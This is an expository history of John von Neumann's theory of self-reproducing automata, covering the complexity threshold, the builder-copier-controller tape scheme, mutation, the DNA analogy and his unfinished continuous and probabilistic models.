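# Von Neumann's self-replicating automata and the move from cellular grids to continuous physical models

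## The question von Neumann asked

A self-replicating machine builds another machine of its own kind. Living cells do this routinely. In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) asked whether an artificial machine could do it too, and over the next five years he worked out the first rigorous theory of how one might. He called the process "self-reproduction", though many later writers prefer "self-replication".

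Von Neumann came to the subject through computers, having drawn up the logical design of one of the earliest electronic machines. He wanted a general theory of automata that would cover computers, cells and nervous systems. An automaton is a machine, real or on paper, whose next state follows by fixed rules from its present state and its inputs. He focused on two problems of complexity. Unreliable parts limit how complex a machine can become, and self-replication seems to require a machine that is already very complex.

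### Machine tools and organisms

Von Neumann published the puzzle in 1951 in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, where he contrasted two observations. The first is that if automaton A can build automaton B, A must in some way contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to interpret that description and do the building. A should therefore be more complicated than B, just as a machine tool in a factory is more complicated than the parts it makes. If machines build machines, each generation should be simpler than the last.

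Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

In his 1949 lectures, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) considered whether a gene needs to fully describe the organism that will grow from it. Because a gene acts only inside another organism, it may need only a few cues for choosing among a few alternatives. He allowed that this might account for ordinary reproduction, but it does not account for evolution, which started from simple things in lifeless surroundings, where nothing could have held a description of what came later.

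He also saw why self-reproduction matters for biology. By any reasonable theory of probability, a living organism is a very unlikely arrangement of parts. Self-reproduction removes most of this difficulty, because only the first organism has to arise by chance and the rest can be copies.

Von Neumann's listeners tended to think the answer was too obvious to discuss, though they disagreed about what it was. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, surveyed the unfinished work after von Neumann's death. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) recalled that von Neumann did not want to hear that everybody knows automata can reproduce themselves, or that everybody knows they cannot.

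### A threshold of complexity

He answered that both observations are correct, but for machines of different complexity. Below some minimum level of complexity, each automaton can build only automata simpler than itself, so construction degenerates. Above that level, an automaton can build others as complex as itself or more complex, and the process can sustain itself or grow.

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things", not how intricate an object looks. He admitted that he could neither define it properly nor measure it, so he used a crude count of elementary parts. He thought that with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum number of parts would be "in the millions".

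That number was a guess. Von Neumann said at the time that he had no good estimate, but he expected somebody to produce one before long, with considerable work. The figure also comes from a badly recorded lecture that his editor had to reconstruct. In his 1948 lecture, which was printed in his lifetime, he spoke only of "a certain minimum level".

The count also depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that if the parts are so large that each is nearly an organism, the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. If they are as small as atoms, the inquiry gets stuck in the physics of matter and never reaches organisation. For his later grid design, the book chapter *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, gives a rough figure of about 200,000 grid cells for one machine and its instructions, which shows how much the total can shift. A grid cell is not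 equivalent to a girder or a switch, so this figure neither confirms nor corrects the millions.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that "complexity threshold" is a modern label. Von Neumann wrote of a "critical size". Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton, which is more exact than counting parts. The number still depends on the choice of parts, because the description gets shorter if the surroundings supply elaborate ready-made components.

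Von Neumann also supported one half of the claim better than the other. One working design is enough to show that automata above some size can reproduce, and he later outlined one. Showing that everything below some size degenerates would have required an argument about all small automata, which he did not give. In 1948 he said only that complication at its lower levels is "probably" degenerative.

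### From Turing's machines to machines that build

Von Neumann took his method from the English logician Alan Turing, who in the 1930s gave an exact definition of a computing automaton. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape that can grow without limit. The tape is divided into squares, each either marked or blank. At each step the machine inspects one square. Its present state and the contents of the square determine what it writes, whether the tape moves by a square, and which state comes next. A table of these responses completely defines the machine. With *n* states and two kinds of square, the table has 2*n* entries.

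Turing proved that a single Turing machine can simulate any other. This universal machine reads a description of the other machine from its tape, looks up what that machine would do at each step, and does it. Von Neumann explained that it can simulate even a machine twice its size because the extra size goes into the description. The universal machine only has to look up instructions and follow them, much as a person does with a dictionary and a grammar.

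This gave him a precedent for the threshold. A machine that is too simple can never do certain computations, whatever instructions it receives. Once a machine reaches a definite, finite level of complexity, it can do them if its instructions are long enough. Von Neumann also linked the threshold to another of Turing's results, that no automaton can predict the behaviour of every other automaton. He concluded that a simple object is easier to describe than to build, but that it is harder to say what a sufficiently complicated object can do than to build it.

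Turing's machines fall short as a model of self-replication in one respect, which is that they only read and write marks. A Turing machine that prints its own table has produced a text, and somebody still has to build the machine. Copying a text is also a weak form of self-replication, because the text need not contain the machinery that copies it. As Zhang and colleagues observe, when a photocopier duplicates a sheet of paper, the scanner and the copier are not on the sheet.

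Von Neumann needed automata that build other automata from the same material as themselves. He asked his audience to imagine a reservoir in which a dozen or so kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. He then asked whether somebody could assemble a machine from these parts that, once in the reservoir, would build others exactly like itself. He answered yes, with a scheme in which a builder, a copier and a controller all work from one coded description.

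### Why spreading is not enough

A cellular automaton is a simple setting for testing what "builds others like itself" should mean. It is a grid of identical cells, each in one of finitely many states. At each step, all the cells update together under one rule, which determines a cell's next state from its own present state and those of its neighbours. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, also requires that one state be blank, and that a blank cell stay blank if all its neighbours are blank. A machine in such a world is a pattern of cell states, and the cells themselves do not move.

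In a grid with only two states, blank and marked, a simple rule marks a blank cell whenever one of its neighbours is marked. If each cell has four neighbours, a single marked cell becomes 5 after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. By a loose definition, the marked cell has reproduced, with none of the complexity that von Neumann thought necessary. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, uses this "infection" grid as a case that any sound definition must exclude, because the surroundings copy the object and the object contributes nothing.

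Von Neumann had met the same problem with crystals. A growing crystal makes more of itself, yet, as he put it, nobody is willing to call it self-reproductive. He therefore required that the copies be able to inherit random changes. The infection grid fails this test. If a marked cell is blanked, its neighbours mark it again, and there is no third state in which a variation could survive and pass to the next cell.

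Requiring variation would also exclude a machine that could only build perfect copies of itself, though most people would call it self-replicating. A common compromise is to speak of non-trivial self-replication, meaning that the structure's own organisation does the copying. Without some condition of this kind, the threshold would be meaningless because even a drop of dye would cross it.

### The five questions

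In the manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann broke the problem into five questions and gave them letters.

- **(A) Logical universality.** When can a class of automata carry out every logical operation that finite means allow? Can a single automaton do so, given a standard attachment such as an unlimited tape?
- **(B) Constructibility.** Can one automaton build another from suitable raw materials, and which automata can a given automaton build?
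- **(C) Construction-universality.** Can a single automaton build every other automaton? Such a machine is now known as a universal constructor.
- **(D) Self-reproduction.** Can an automaton build others exactly like itself? Can it perform further tasks as well, such as building other machines to order?
- **(E) Evolution.** Can automata that build automata progress from simple types to increasingly complicated ones, and from less efficient types to more efficient ones?

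He regarded Turing's work as having settled (A), and he promised to answer yes to (B), (C) and (D), even under the severe restriction of a space as regular as a crystal. He did not commit to an answer to (E), because it requires a clear definition of "efficiency", which he did not have.

Von Neumann aimed to prove that certain automata exist by building them, and he did not claim that his constructions were the best or the smallest possible. A working design therefore gives only an upper bound on the threshold.

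Evolution has remained the hard part of von Neumann's problem. *From Idea to Reality* argues that it mattered to him from the start, because he hoped that self-reproducing machines would grow complex enough to solve real problems. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) divides his problem into self-reproduction and the growth of complexity over generations. It notes that artificial systems in which replicators evolve by Darwinian selection required new mechanisms of heritable variation. A recent toy model, *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023), answers (A) and (D) positively but adds almost nothing to (E) beyond what von Neumann wrote.

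### Five models and an unfinished book

Von Neumann considered five models of self-reproduction but worked out only the cellular one in detail. In the kinematic model, which he was describing by 1948, a machine floating among loose parts picks them up and joins them. This model ignores force and energy. In the cellular model, which he developed in 1952 and 1953 after a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, the machine is a pattern in a grid whose cells each have 29 possible states. The excitation-threshold-fatigue model, part of his plans by October 1952, would have made each cell of that grid from an idealised nerve cell that fires when enough signals arrive and then needs time to recover. The continuous model, which he planned at the same time, would have replaced the grid with partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity varies over space and time. The probabilistic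 model would have let chance decide how states change. It is undated, and his editor pieced it together from remarks on mutation and natural selection.

Von Neumann gave the order of his plan in a letter of 28 October 1952 to his colleague Herman Goldstine, which came with the opening chapter of the manuscript. Chapter 2 was to cover the 29-state grid, Chapter 3 the nerve-cell version and Chapter 4 the continuous version. He named four of the models in a lecture at Princeton in March 1953, leaving out the probabilistic one. When Shannon reviewed the work five years later, he described only the kinematic and cellular models.

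Little of this reached print while von Neumann was alive. He explained the kinematic model to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in June 1948. That September he gave the more general lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, and it was published in 1951. In December 1949 he gave five lectures at the University of Illinois and agreed to turn them into a book. The tape recording had gaps and unintelligible passages, so he decided to use a new manuscript instead. He started it in the autumn of 1952 and seems to have put it aside in 1953. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny published a magazine article, "Man Viewed as a Machine", which drew on the Princeton lectures and the first two chapters of the manuscript. Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, before he had finished the design.

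Arthur Burks, who had helped build the early computer ENIAC and worked with von Neumann on computer design, prepared the papers for publication as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He rebuilt the Illinois lectures from the faulty typescript and two sets of notes, often in his own words. The manuscript was in better order, but it contained errors, some of which needed considerable redesign, and it broke off before the machine's tape unit was quite finished. Burks corrected what he could, put most of his additions in square brackets, and wrote a last chapter showing how to complete the machine.

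## 1948–1949: a machine that builds from floating parts

Von Neumann never wrote a full account of the kinematic model, in which a machine builds a copy of itself from floating parts. Most of what survives about the parts comes from his June 1948 lectures, which Burks reconstructed from listeners' notes and memories when he edited von Neumann's book. The logic of how the machine copies itself is better documented, because von Neumann explained it in the Hixon lecture that September and again at Illinois in 1949.

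The machine can join loose parts together and take apart any assembly it finds, and the supply of parts is practically unlimited. Burks pictured the parts drifting at random on the surface of an infinite lake, so that every kind of part eventually bumps into the machine.

### The eight parts

In June 1948 von Neumann described eight kinds of part, though the list was probably not final. At Illinois he first guessed ten to fifteen kinds, then said fewer than a dozen would do. Time in the model advances in equal steps, and each part takes one step to respond.

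Four of the parts handle signals:

- A stimulus organ passes on a signal if at least one of its inputs is active ("p or q").
- A coincidence organ passes on a signal only if both inputs are active ("p and q").
- An inhibitory organ passes on one input as long as the other is silent ("p and not q").
- A stimuli producer is a source of signals.

With enough of these, a designer can wire up the control circuits of any machine with a finite number of internal states. The other four parts do the physical work:

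- A rigid member is an insulated girder. It holds the machine's frame together and carries no signals.
- A fusing organ welds together two parts that touch its active end.
- A cutting organ undoes a weld.
- A muscle is rigid until a signal reaches it. It then shrinks to zero length within one step, keeps its connections, and stays contracted for as long as the signal lasts.

### Joining and identifying parts

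Burks worked out how these parts would presumably join two girders. One muscle lies between point *a* on the first girder and point *b* on the second, and another lies between *a* and the active end of a fusing organ. The machine signals both muscles, and one step later both have shrunk to nothing, so that *a*, *b* and the active end of the fusing organ all touch. While the muscles stay contracted, the machine signals the fusing organ, which welds *a* to *b* by the next step. When the signals to the muscles stop, they return to their original length and the fusing organ moves clear. At least one end of the muscle between *a* and *b* has to detach from the joint, because *a* and *b* are now in the same place. Von Neumann does not seem to have discussed how a muscle attaches to a part or detaches from it.

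The machine also has to identify the parts it catches, but von Neumann left only a few remarks on how. Two stimulus organs stick out from the machine, and when a loose part touches them, the machine tests it with a signal. A stimulus organ lets the signal through, a girder blocks it, and a muscle contracts.

*Theoretical Background*, part of a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating systems, describes how the machine finds the right parts. The machine looks up the part it needs next, tests the one it is holding, throws it back if it is wrong and catches another. If a dozen kinds of part were equally common, the machine would catch twelve parts on average for every one it used.

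When Burks retold the model in 1969, he had a separate sensing element recognise every kind of part, which assumes the ability without explaining it. He also pointed out the difficulty of finding the exact spot to weld or cut. Either the muscles, welders and cutters need their own senses, or the machine has to coordinate each of them with a sensing element.

In the same 1948 lectures, von Neumann said he suspected that a machine of this kind needs either three dimensions or a Riemann surface, a surface with several connected sheets on which paths can pass without meeting. Burks thought that two dimensions would be enough, because von Neumann's later grid machine copies itself on a flat grid. This evidence is indirect, since nothing moves on the grid and the machine never has to carry a loose part around its own body to the place where it belongs.

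### A tape made of girders

The machine builds from coded instructions on a tape, which von Neumann also made out of girders. The tape is a zigzag chain in which an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. The machine writes a 1 by welding a girder on and erases it by cutting the girder off.

Von Neumann admitted that he used only two symbols because, as a mathematician, he liked minimal notation. Longer side chains could stand for more symbols, and looped chains could carry a nonlinear code. He suspected that the preference for linear codes was mostly "a literary habit".

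Von Neumann thought that exact definitions of all the elementary parts would fit on two printed pages. With those definitions, a tape can describe any machine that the parts can form. He recommended that the tape list the steps for building the machine in order, rather than list its parts and how they fit together. He wrote φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X.

### Builder, copier and controller

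The scheme needs three units:

- A, the builder, takes a tape φ(X) and assembles X from the floating parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes any tape, uses it up and produces two copies of it.
- C, the controller, runs the other two in order. It has B make two copies of φ(X), and then has A build X at the cost of one copy. Finally it ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

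The result is X + φ(X), a machine with its own tape attached. X can be any machine made from the parts, so von Neumann let X be A + B + C itself.

| Stage | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| B doubles the tape | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| A builds from one copy | (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| C attaches the other copy and cuts the product loose | (A + B + C), and separately (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |

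The offspring is a complete copy of the original, but the parent has lost its tape and cannot reproduce again. Burks noted that having B make three copies of the tape instead of two would fix this, because A uses up one and each machine ends with its own tape.

The problem does not arise in the 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. There A builds first without destroying the tape, and B copies it afterwards. (The lettering differs as well: D stands for the whole A + B + C in that version, and F for any extra machine.)

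The scheme also lets the machine make something besides itself. Let D be any other machine, and let the tape describe A + B + C + D. Then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

The offspring carries D, and so does every generation after it. Von Neumann regarded such by-products as normal for a self-reproducing organism.

Neither A nor B contradicts the rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product. A needs a description as complicated as the thing it builds, and B only copies a tape. C only switches the other two on, joins things together and separates them. The combination can reproduce itself, although none of the three can do so alone.

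### Why the scheme is not circular

Von Neumann argued that the order of his definitions keeps them from being circular, even though the tape describes the machine that reads it. He defined A and B exactly before he chose any X, and he defined C in terms that apply to every X. Only then did he substitute A + B + C for X. In the 1948 lecture he made the same point about the order of construction, saying that the machine already exists when its tape is written and that attaching the tape does not alter it.

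*Theoretical Background* records another common objection. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

The machine avoids this difficulty because it does not have to *build* everything it passes on. The description on the tape, φ(A + B + C), covers only the builder, copier and controller. The tape does not need to describe itself, because B copies it without interpreting it.

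Von Neumann later showed with numbers why the description has to stay outside the machine it describes. In his 1952 manuscript on grid-based machines, a machine in a rectangle of α by β cells needs a tape of at least 2αβ + 12 cells, which is more than twice the size of the machine and so cannot fit inside it. The copier avoids this problem because it has a fixed size but can copy a tape of any length.

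### Reading a description or inspecting the machine

Von Neumann considered a machine without a tape, a machine tool that could examine any object, list its parts and connections, and build another from the list. Because the tool could also examine itself, he called this "quite close to self-reproduction".

In 1949 von Neumann gave practical reasons for preferring a tape. He argued that any method of copying an object goes through a description anyway, so it is simpler to start with one. He also said that a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the pieces already listed. A tape is easy to copy because it is a chain that runs in a line.

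By 1952 von Neumann had a deeper reason for having the machine copy from a tape instead of from the original machine. To inspect a part, a machine has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. A tape stays unchanged during inspection, but a working machine reacts, and a signal meant for one part may set off others, so the original changes.

He also thought it very likely that any procedure for copying a machine directly, without a description supplied in advance, would run into contradictions like Richard's paradox. In that paradox, someone lists every phrase that defines a certain kind of function, then uses the list to write a phrase defining a function of that kind that none of them defines. The new phrase belongs on the list but cannot be on it.

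Later work showed that he had been too pessimistic. According to *Theoretical Background*, Thatcher showed in 1970 that a machine can begin with only a partial description of itself, wired into its circuits. When stimulated, the circuits write this description into the machine's memory. The description leaves out only the wiring that wrote it, and the machine can work out that wiring's structure from the description if the wiring is simple enough.

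In 1976 Richard Laing also removed the wired-in description. His machines are chains of molecule-like units that slide along one another, exchange signals and pick up new units from the surroundings at their ends. They combine von Neumann's moving parts with the exact rules of a grid. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an early version in which ten kinds of unit are enough to compute and build. These units write a 0 or a 1, move left or right, halt, do nothing, mark the two ends of a conditional jump, cut a connection, and turn a blank unit into a needed one.

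Laing's self-inspecting machine starts with no description of itself. It copies itself as follows:

1. The machine builds four temporary helpers: an analyser, an inferrer, a general-purpose constructor and a destroyer.
2. The analyser moves over the machine and identifies its units. The inferrer uses the results to have the new constructor build an emitter, a device that writes out the machine's description.
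3. The emitter writes the description, and the temporary destroyer removes the emitter.
4. The machine's own destroyer removes the four helpers.
5. The machine's own constructor builds a copy of the machine from the description, and its destroyer then removes the description.

A description still appears, but only while the machine needs it. In other versions, the machine acts on each piece of information as it arrives and never stores a complete description.

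Von Neumann's worry about inspecting an active original still applies to these machines. *Theoretical Background* suggests pairing an active machine with one that is passive, or that becomes passive on a signal, so that the active one can inspect something stable. Freitas and Merkle add that inspection gets harder as machines become more complicated. They also report an objection by Friedman that inspection may work among von Neumann's floating parts, where a machine could read a part number off each piece, but that he could not see how sensors would reach the interior of a molecular machine, which makes up most of it.

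### What happens when something changes

The two methods of copying also differ in what the offspring inherit. A machine that copies itself by inspection also copies any damage or alteration since it was built, whereas a machine with a tape builds from the tape regardless of any changes to its body.

Von Neumann used the tape design to explain mutation, by which he meant a random change of one element anywhere in the system. He called a mutation in the body of A, B or C lethal because it usually prevents the machine from completing a copy. For example, a fault in C may cause it to start A and B at the wrong time or fail to make the necessary connections.

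A change to the tape has a delayed effect. The machine itself still works, and it builds what the altered tape describes. If the change lies in the passage about A, B or C, the next generation is sterile. If it lies in the passage about D, the machine builds a different by-product D′ and reproduction goes on as before:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) produces (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′).

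Von Neumann did not discuss a change to the body of D, but the result follows from his scheme. The tape still describes the original D, so the offspring get D without the change.

He counted the change from D to D′ as a heritable mutation because B copies a tape without checking its contents, so the alteration reaches every later generation. He had found that growing crystals lack this ability to pass on changes. The result also fits the pattern he expected from biology, in which a random mutation is probably lethal but is sometimes harmless and inherited. He did not estimate how likely each outcome is, which would depend on how much of the tape describes D.

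In *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, Taylor calls the tape's room for instructions for any extra machine D the crucial feature for the design's ability to evolve. The tape keeps the instructions for reproduction separate from all others, so changes to D cannot interfere with reproduction. A machine that copies itself by inspecting its own parts generally has no part that can change without risking reproduction.

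Taylor also sees an advantage in a tape that lists building steps, because mutations to it can have effects of many sizes. Changing an early step can alter the whole structure, while changing a late step only adjusts a detail.

Inheriting every alteration is also risky. Freitas and Merkle cite Peter Silcox's warning that a random change might disable the subsystem meant to stop a machine from evolving, and that a self-inspecting machine would pass this loss on to all its descendants. They conclude that the designer should spread these controls over many places in the machine, so that offspring that lose them cannot work.

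### The comparison with DNA

Von Neumann drew the biological parallel himself in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The tape functions roughly as a gene, and the copier performs the basic act of reproduction, duplicating the genetic material. A machine that reproduces itself and makes a by-product resembles a gene that reproduces itself and causes the cell to make a particular enzyme.

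He said this more than four years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. Rocha points out, however, that Avery, MacLeod and McCarty had already identified DNA as the carrier of genetic information in 1944.

Biologists later found that cells use DNA as von Neumann's machine uses its tape. Cells interpret it to make proteins, and copy it without interpretation to pass it on. Freitas and Merkle match the builder to the ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and the copier to the enzyme DNA polymerase. They match the controller to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the tape to DNA. They add that the match is incomplete because cells are more complicated.

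The controller is the loosest of these matches. A 2017 computer model, *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture*, has a copier, an "expressor" that builds, a genome and a payload, but no separate controller. What its machines do depends on how they bind to one another. In *DNA droplets for intelligent and dynamical artificial cells* (2023), networks of chemical reactions jointly fill the roles of builder, copier and controller, and they need a body, such as a fatty membrane, to hold them.

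In 1948 von Neumann pointed out one weakness in the parallel between his machine's tape and a gene. The tape describes its product in full, while a gene probably gives only cues. He thought this simplification in genes was important in its own right, and that biologists would be very far from understanding natural processes unless they tried to explain it.

Cells also reproduce differently from von Neumann's machine, which builds a separate machine and cuts it loose. A cell makes more of its own machinery and then divides, so each half starts with working parts that it did not have to build. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) stresses that each half also needs an enclosed compartment and a stock of chemicals to begin the next cycle, and that all copying of genomes ultimately depends on living, metabolising cells. Von Neumann's scheme has no equivalent of metabolism.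 It closely resembles DNA in using one description in two ways, but its machinery is much less like a cell's.

### The half of the problem he left out

The kinematic model ignores force and energy, so a muscle contracts to zero length no matter what load it pulls, and no part runs out of energy. Von Neumann planned to leave out fuel at first and perhaps add a battery to the list of parts later.

He also left out where the parts come from. As *Theoretical Background* points out, the machine is given fairly sophisticated parts. It never has to make a muscle or a coincidence organ from raw material.

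Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that fixing the parts by axiom had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. He had given up explaining how such parts could consist of real molecules. He had also set aside what he called the most intriguing and important question, why the parts found in nature are what they are. Some of these natural parts are very large molecules and others are large aggregates. They range from a few microns to a few decimetres, at least a hundred thousand times larger than truly elementary particles.

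The remaining question was how to organise given parts into a working whole. The A + B + C scheme is a strong result because it works with any set of parts that can form a builder, a copier and a controller. Von Neumann never showed in detail that his floating parts could form all three. He said that the design would be laborious but not difficult in principle.

Burks was less confident about the moving parts, and thought it would be hard to write a complete set of rules for them that was both simple and instructive. The motions are too unlike real mechanics and chemistry to be interesting for their own sake, and they add nothing to the logic. Von Neumann soon turned to a grid of fixed cells, where he could state every rule exactly.

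## Von Neumann's unfinished plan for a continuous model

Von Neumann intended to go beyond the grid. In a letter to Herman Goldstine dated 28 October 1952, he wrote that he hoped to say something in Chapter 4 about a "continuous" rather than a "crystalline" (grid-based) model. As far as he could then see, the model would use "a system of non-linear partial differential equations, essentially of the diffusion type".

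Diffusion is the spreading of a substance from where there is more of it to where there is less, like ink in still water. An equation of this type commonly has the form

∂u/∂t = D∇²u + f(u, v, …)

where u and v are quantities such as the concentrations of two chemicals at each point. The left side is the rate at which u changes at a point. The term D∇²u is the effect of diffusion, which raises u wherever it is lower than in the immediate surroundings, and D sets how fast. The function f covers whatever happens on the spot, such as a reaction between the chemicals. A system has one such equation for each quantity.

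No equation by von Neumann for this model survives. The evidence is the letter, some paragraphs in the manuscript, and an account that Burks wrote for von Neumann's book. Burks based his account largely on conversations with people who had discussed the models with von Neumann. Richard Laing, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, called von Neumann's intentions for his last three models "almost entirely a matter of conjecture".

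### A neuron that needs to recover

The plan had an intermediate step, the excitation-threshold-fatigue model, in which neuron-like units would perform the functions of each 29-state cell, carrying signals and turning blank neighbours into working parts. Von Neumann described it in the manuscript as more natural than the 29-state model but technically harder.

Von Neumann started from the idealised neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which fires when enough of its inputs are active. In his 1949 lectures, he explained that networks of these neurons can do anything one can describe exactly in words. He also said that the model leaves memory and fatigue unexplained.

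Von Neumann used "fatigue" to mean that a nerve cell cannot fire again immediately, and that a stronger stimulus makes it fire again sooner. A nerve can therefore signal a quantity such as blood pressure by how often it fires. He suspected that nature uses this method instead of digits because it is more reliable. Because of fatigue, storing one binary digit in a circuit of such cells would take six to a dozen of them.

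Von Neumann never described how an idealised neuron with fatigue would work, so Burks put one together from his other remarks. It has three properties:

- The **threshold** is the number of active inputs that make a rested neuron fire.
- The **absolute refractory period** is the time just after firing, when no input can make it fire again.
- The **relative refractory period** follows. The neuron can fire during this time, but it needs more active inputs than usual.

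(Physiologists call this refractoriness, and keep the word "fatigue" for the slower rise in threshold after repeated firing.)

A neuron with a fatigue period has to keep track of how long ago it fired, so it is itself a small automaton. In the last of his March 1953 lectures at Princeton, von Neumann suggested that most of the 29 states could come from a neuron with a threshold of 2 and a fatigue period of 6, but it is unclear how. On the simplest reading, a unit that counts six steps after firing needs only six or seven internal states, so each cell would have to contain more than one unit or some additional machinery.

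Laing thought this model would have been fairly straightforward, because ordinary McCulloch–Pitts neurons can already perform the switching and delays that a 29-state cell needs. He saw it mainly as an attempt to restate the grid design in more biological terms. If he was right, fatigue would have made the model more realistic without letting its machines do anything new.

### From neurons to equations

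Burks thought that von Neumann probably came to the differential equations through this neuron. When a real neuron fires, several things happen in turn:

1. Signals arrive from other neurons and together reach the threshold.
2. Sodium ions flow into the cell and change its electrical charge.
3. The change travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre.
4. Potassium ions flow out and restore the charge. The cell recovers its original balance of sodium and potassium later.

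Equations for these flows would describe excitation, threshold and fatigue together. Burks concluded that von Neumann chose diffusion-type equations because diffusion is fundamental to these processes.

This guess is plausible, but the letter doesn't mention ions. Laing gives a similar account, but he follows Burks and so adds no independent evidence. Burks also mentions that von Neumann had trained as a chemical engineer and knew complex reactions well, which might have led him to the same equations without reasoning from neurons.

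The reason for non-linear equations is firmer. In a linear system, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each one alone. A neuron with threshold 2 breaks this rule, because neither input alone makes it fire but both together do. Burks pointed out that the kinematic, cellular and neuron models all depend on this kind of switching, and on loops with feedback and delay. A continuous model with the same switching would need non-linear equations.

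Burks compared the plan with Turing's 1952 paper on how patterns form in a developing organism, which relied almost entirely on linear equations for chemicals that react and diffuse. Von Neumann's task was much larger, because his equations had to account for everything essential to a self-reproducing system. Burks listed mass, entropy, kinetic energy, reaction rates, the concentrations of enzymes and hormones, coding and control among the factors that might matter. Von Neumann recognised that these equations would be far more complex than the ones mathematicians usually studied.

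### What he expected from the continuous case

In the manuscript, von Neumann wrote that the available indications "point strongly" towards three conclusions about the grid and the continuous medium:

- **(X)** The general possibilities are about the same in both.
- **(Y)** The continuous case is mathematically much more difficult.
- **(Z)** If mathematicians develop suitable methods for it, the continuous case will be more satisfactory and will apply more widely.

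He gave a reason only for (Y), saying that the continuous case leads to non-linear partial differential equations. He had worked on these equations himself, and in 1949 he told his Illinois audience that mathematicians could say practically nothing about most of them. He gave two examples of unexpected solutions. For a gas without viscosity, only smooth solutions seemed possible, yet sudden jumps called shocks turned out to be very important. In turbulence, a highly symmetric problem has important solutions that lack that symmetry, and sixty years of work had brought very little progress. Because of these difficulties, von Neumann turned to the grid first.

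(Z) is a surmise about mathematics that did not yet exist. It fits von Neumann's general outlook. He thought formal logic was hard to work with partly because it is cut off from mathematical analysis, the branch that deals with continuous quantities, and he expected the theory of automata to move towards analysis. This outlook explains why he wanted a continuous model, but it does not show that one would apply more widely.

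(X) is also a surmise, and it matters most for self-replication. If it holds, a continuous medium can contain a machine that builds any other machine, including a copy of itself. Von Neumann promised to discuss the matter later in the manuscript but never did.

Burks gave some support for (X). Scientists often model a continuous system on a digital computer by dividing it into small cells, treating each cell as uniform, and solving the resulting step-by-step equations. Burks thought of the 29-state rule as the step-by-step version of the continuous model's equations, with the machine's design supplying their boundary conditions.

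The comparison does not establish (X). A grid of cells can approximate a differential equation well under the right conditions, but it does not follow that every rule for cells approximates some diffusion equation. The 29 states in von Neumann's grid are labels, such as "pass signals to the left", rather than quantities. Establishing (X) requires equations that behave as a grid does, which Stephen Omohundro tried to produce in the 1980s.

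### Two ways off the grid

Von Neumann's continuous model is easy to confuse with his kinematic model because both use continuous space, but a machine's parts move only in the kinematic model.

In the manuscript, von Neumann gave up moving parts before he chose between cells and a continuous medium. He wanted a first study to avoid geometry, kinematics, mechanics, physics, chemistry and physiology, which could be added later in about that order. He therefore assumed stationary objects that stay quiescent until something activates them. These could be separate cells or the infinitely small elements of a continuous medium. A machine in the continuous model would have been a pattern in a stationary medium, although substances might spread through the medium.

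Von Neumann admitted that doing without motion has a drawback. Moving an object without changing it is simple in nature, but on the grid it is about as complex as reproduction. Burks explained in 1969 that moving an object on the grid means making a copy in the new place and destroying the original.

Von Neumann wrote that he had bypassed motion by passing from continuous space to a crystal. This wording can mislead readers into thinking that a return to continuous space would bring motion back. He never explained whether a pattern could move more easily in his continuous medium than on the grid.

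JohnnyVon is a simulation of T-shaped particles that drift in a virtual liquid and join into chains that copy themselves. In *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics*, Smith, Turney and Ewaschuk (2002) presented it as following a path that von Neumann had sketched. They wrote that one step on that path was to move from cellular automata to "the continuous space of classical physics", citing pages 91–99 of his book.

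Those pages only partly support this. They contain the plan to follow the grid with a continuous model, and diffusion belongs to classical physics. But the only model with moving parts they describe is the kinematic one, which came before the grid. Smith and colleagues also wrote that von Neumann's ultimate goal was to design physical machines. On the cited pages, Burks gives a more theoretical purpose for the continuous model, to understand the logic and mathematics of self-reproduction.

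Smith and colleagues relate JohnnyVon to both the kinematic and the continuous model. It is much closer to the kinematic model, with simulated forces added.

| Model | Space | What a machine is made of | Do the parts move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Continuous | Separate parts joined together | Yes, with force and energy ignored |
| Cellular | Grid | A pattern of cell states | No |
| Continuous (planned) | Continuous | A pattern in a medium | No, though substances may spread |
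| JohnnyVon | Continuous | Separate particles joined together | Yes, under simulated forces |

Smith and colleagues also state that all five of von Neumann's models combined a universal computer with a universal constructor, but this is a guess for the three models he never worked out.

### Chance and unreliable parts

The probabilistic model is the vaguest of the five. Its rules give only the probability of each next state. Burks believed that von Neumann hoped to use a grid of this kind to study evolution, his question (E), as well as self-reproduction.

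Random change is the source of something new in Burks's version, but Laing imagined it as a fault to be overcome. He guessed that groups of neuron-like units would do the work of single neurons, so that the machine would stay reliable when some units failed.

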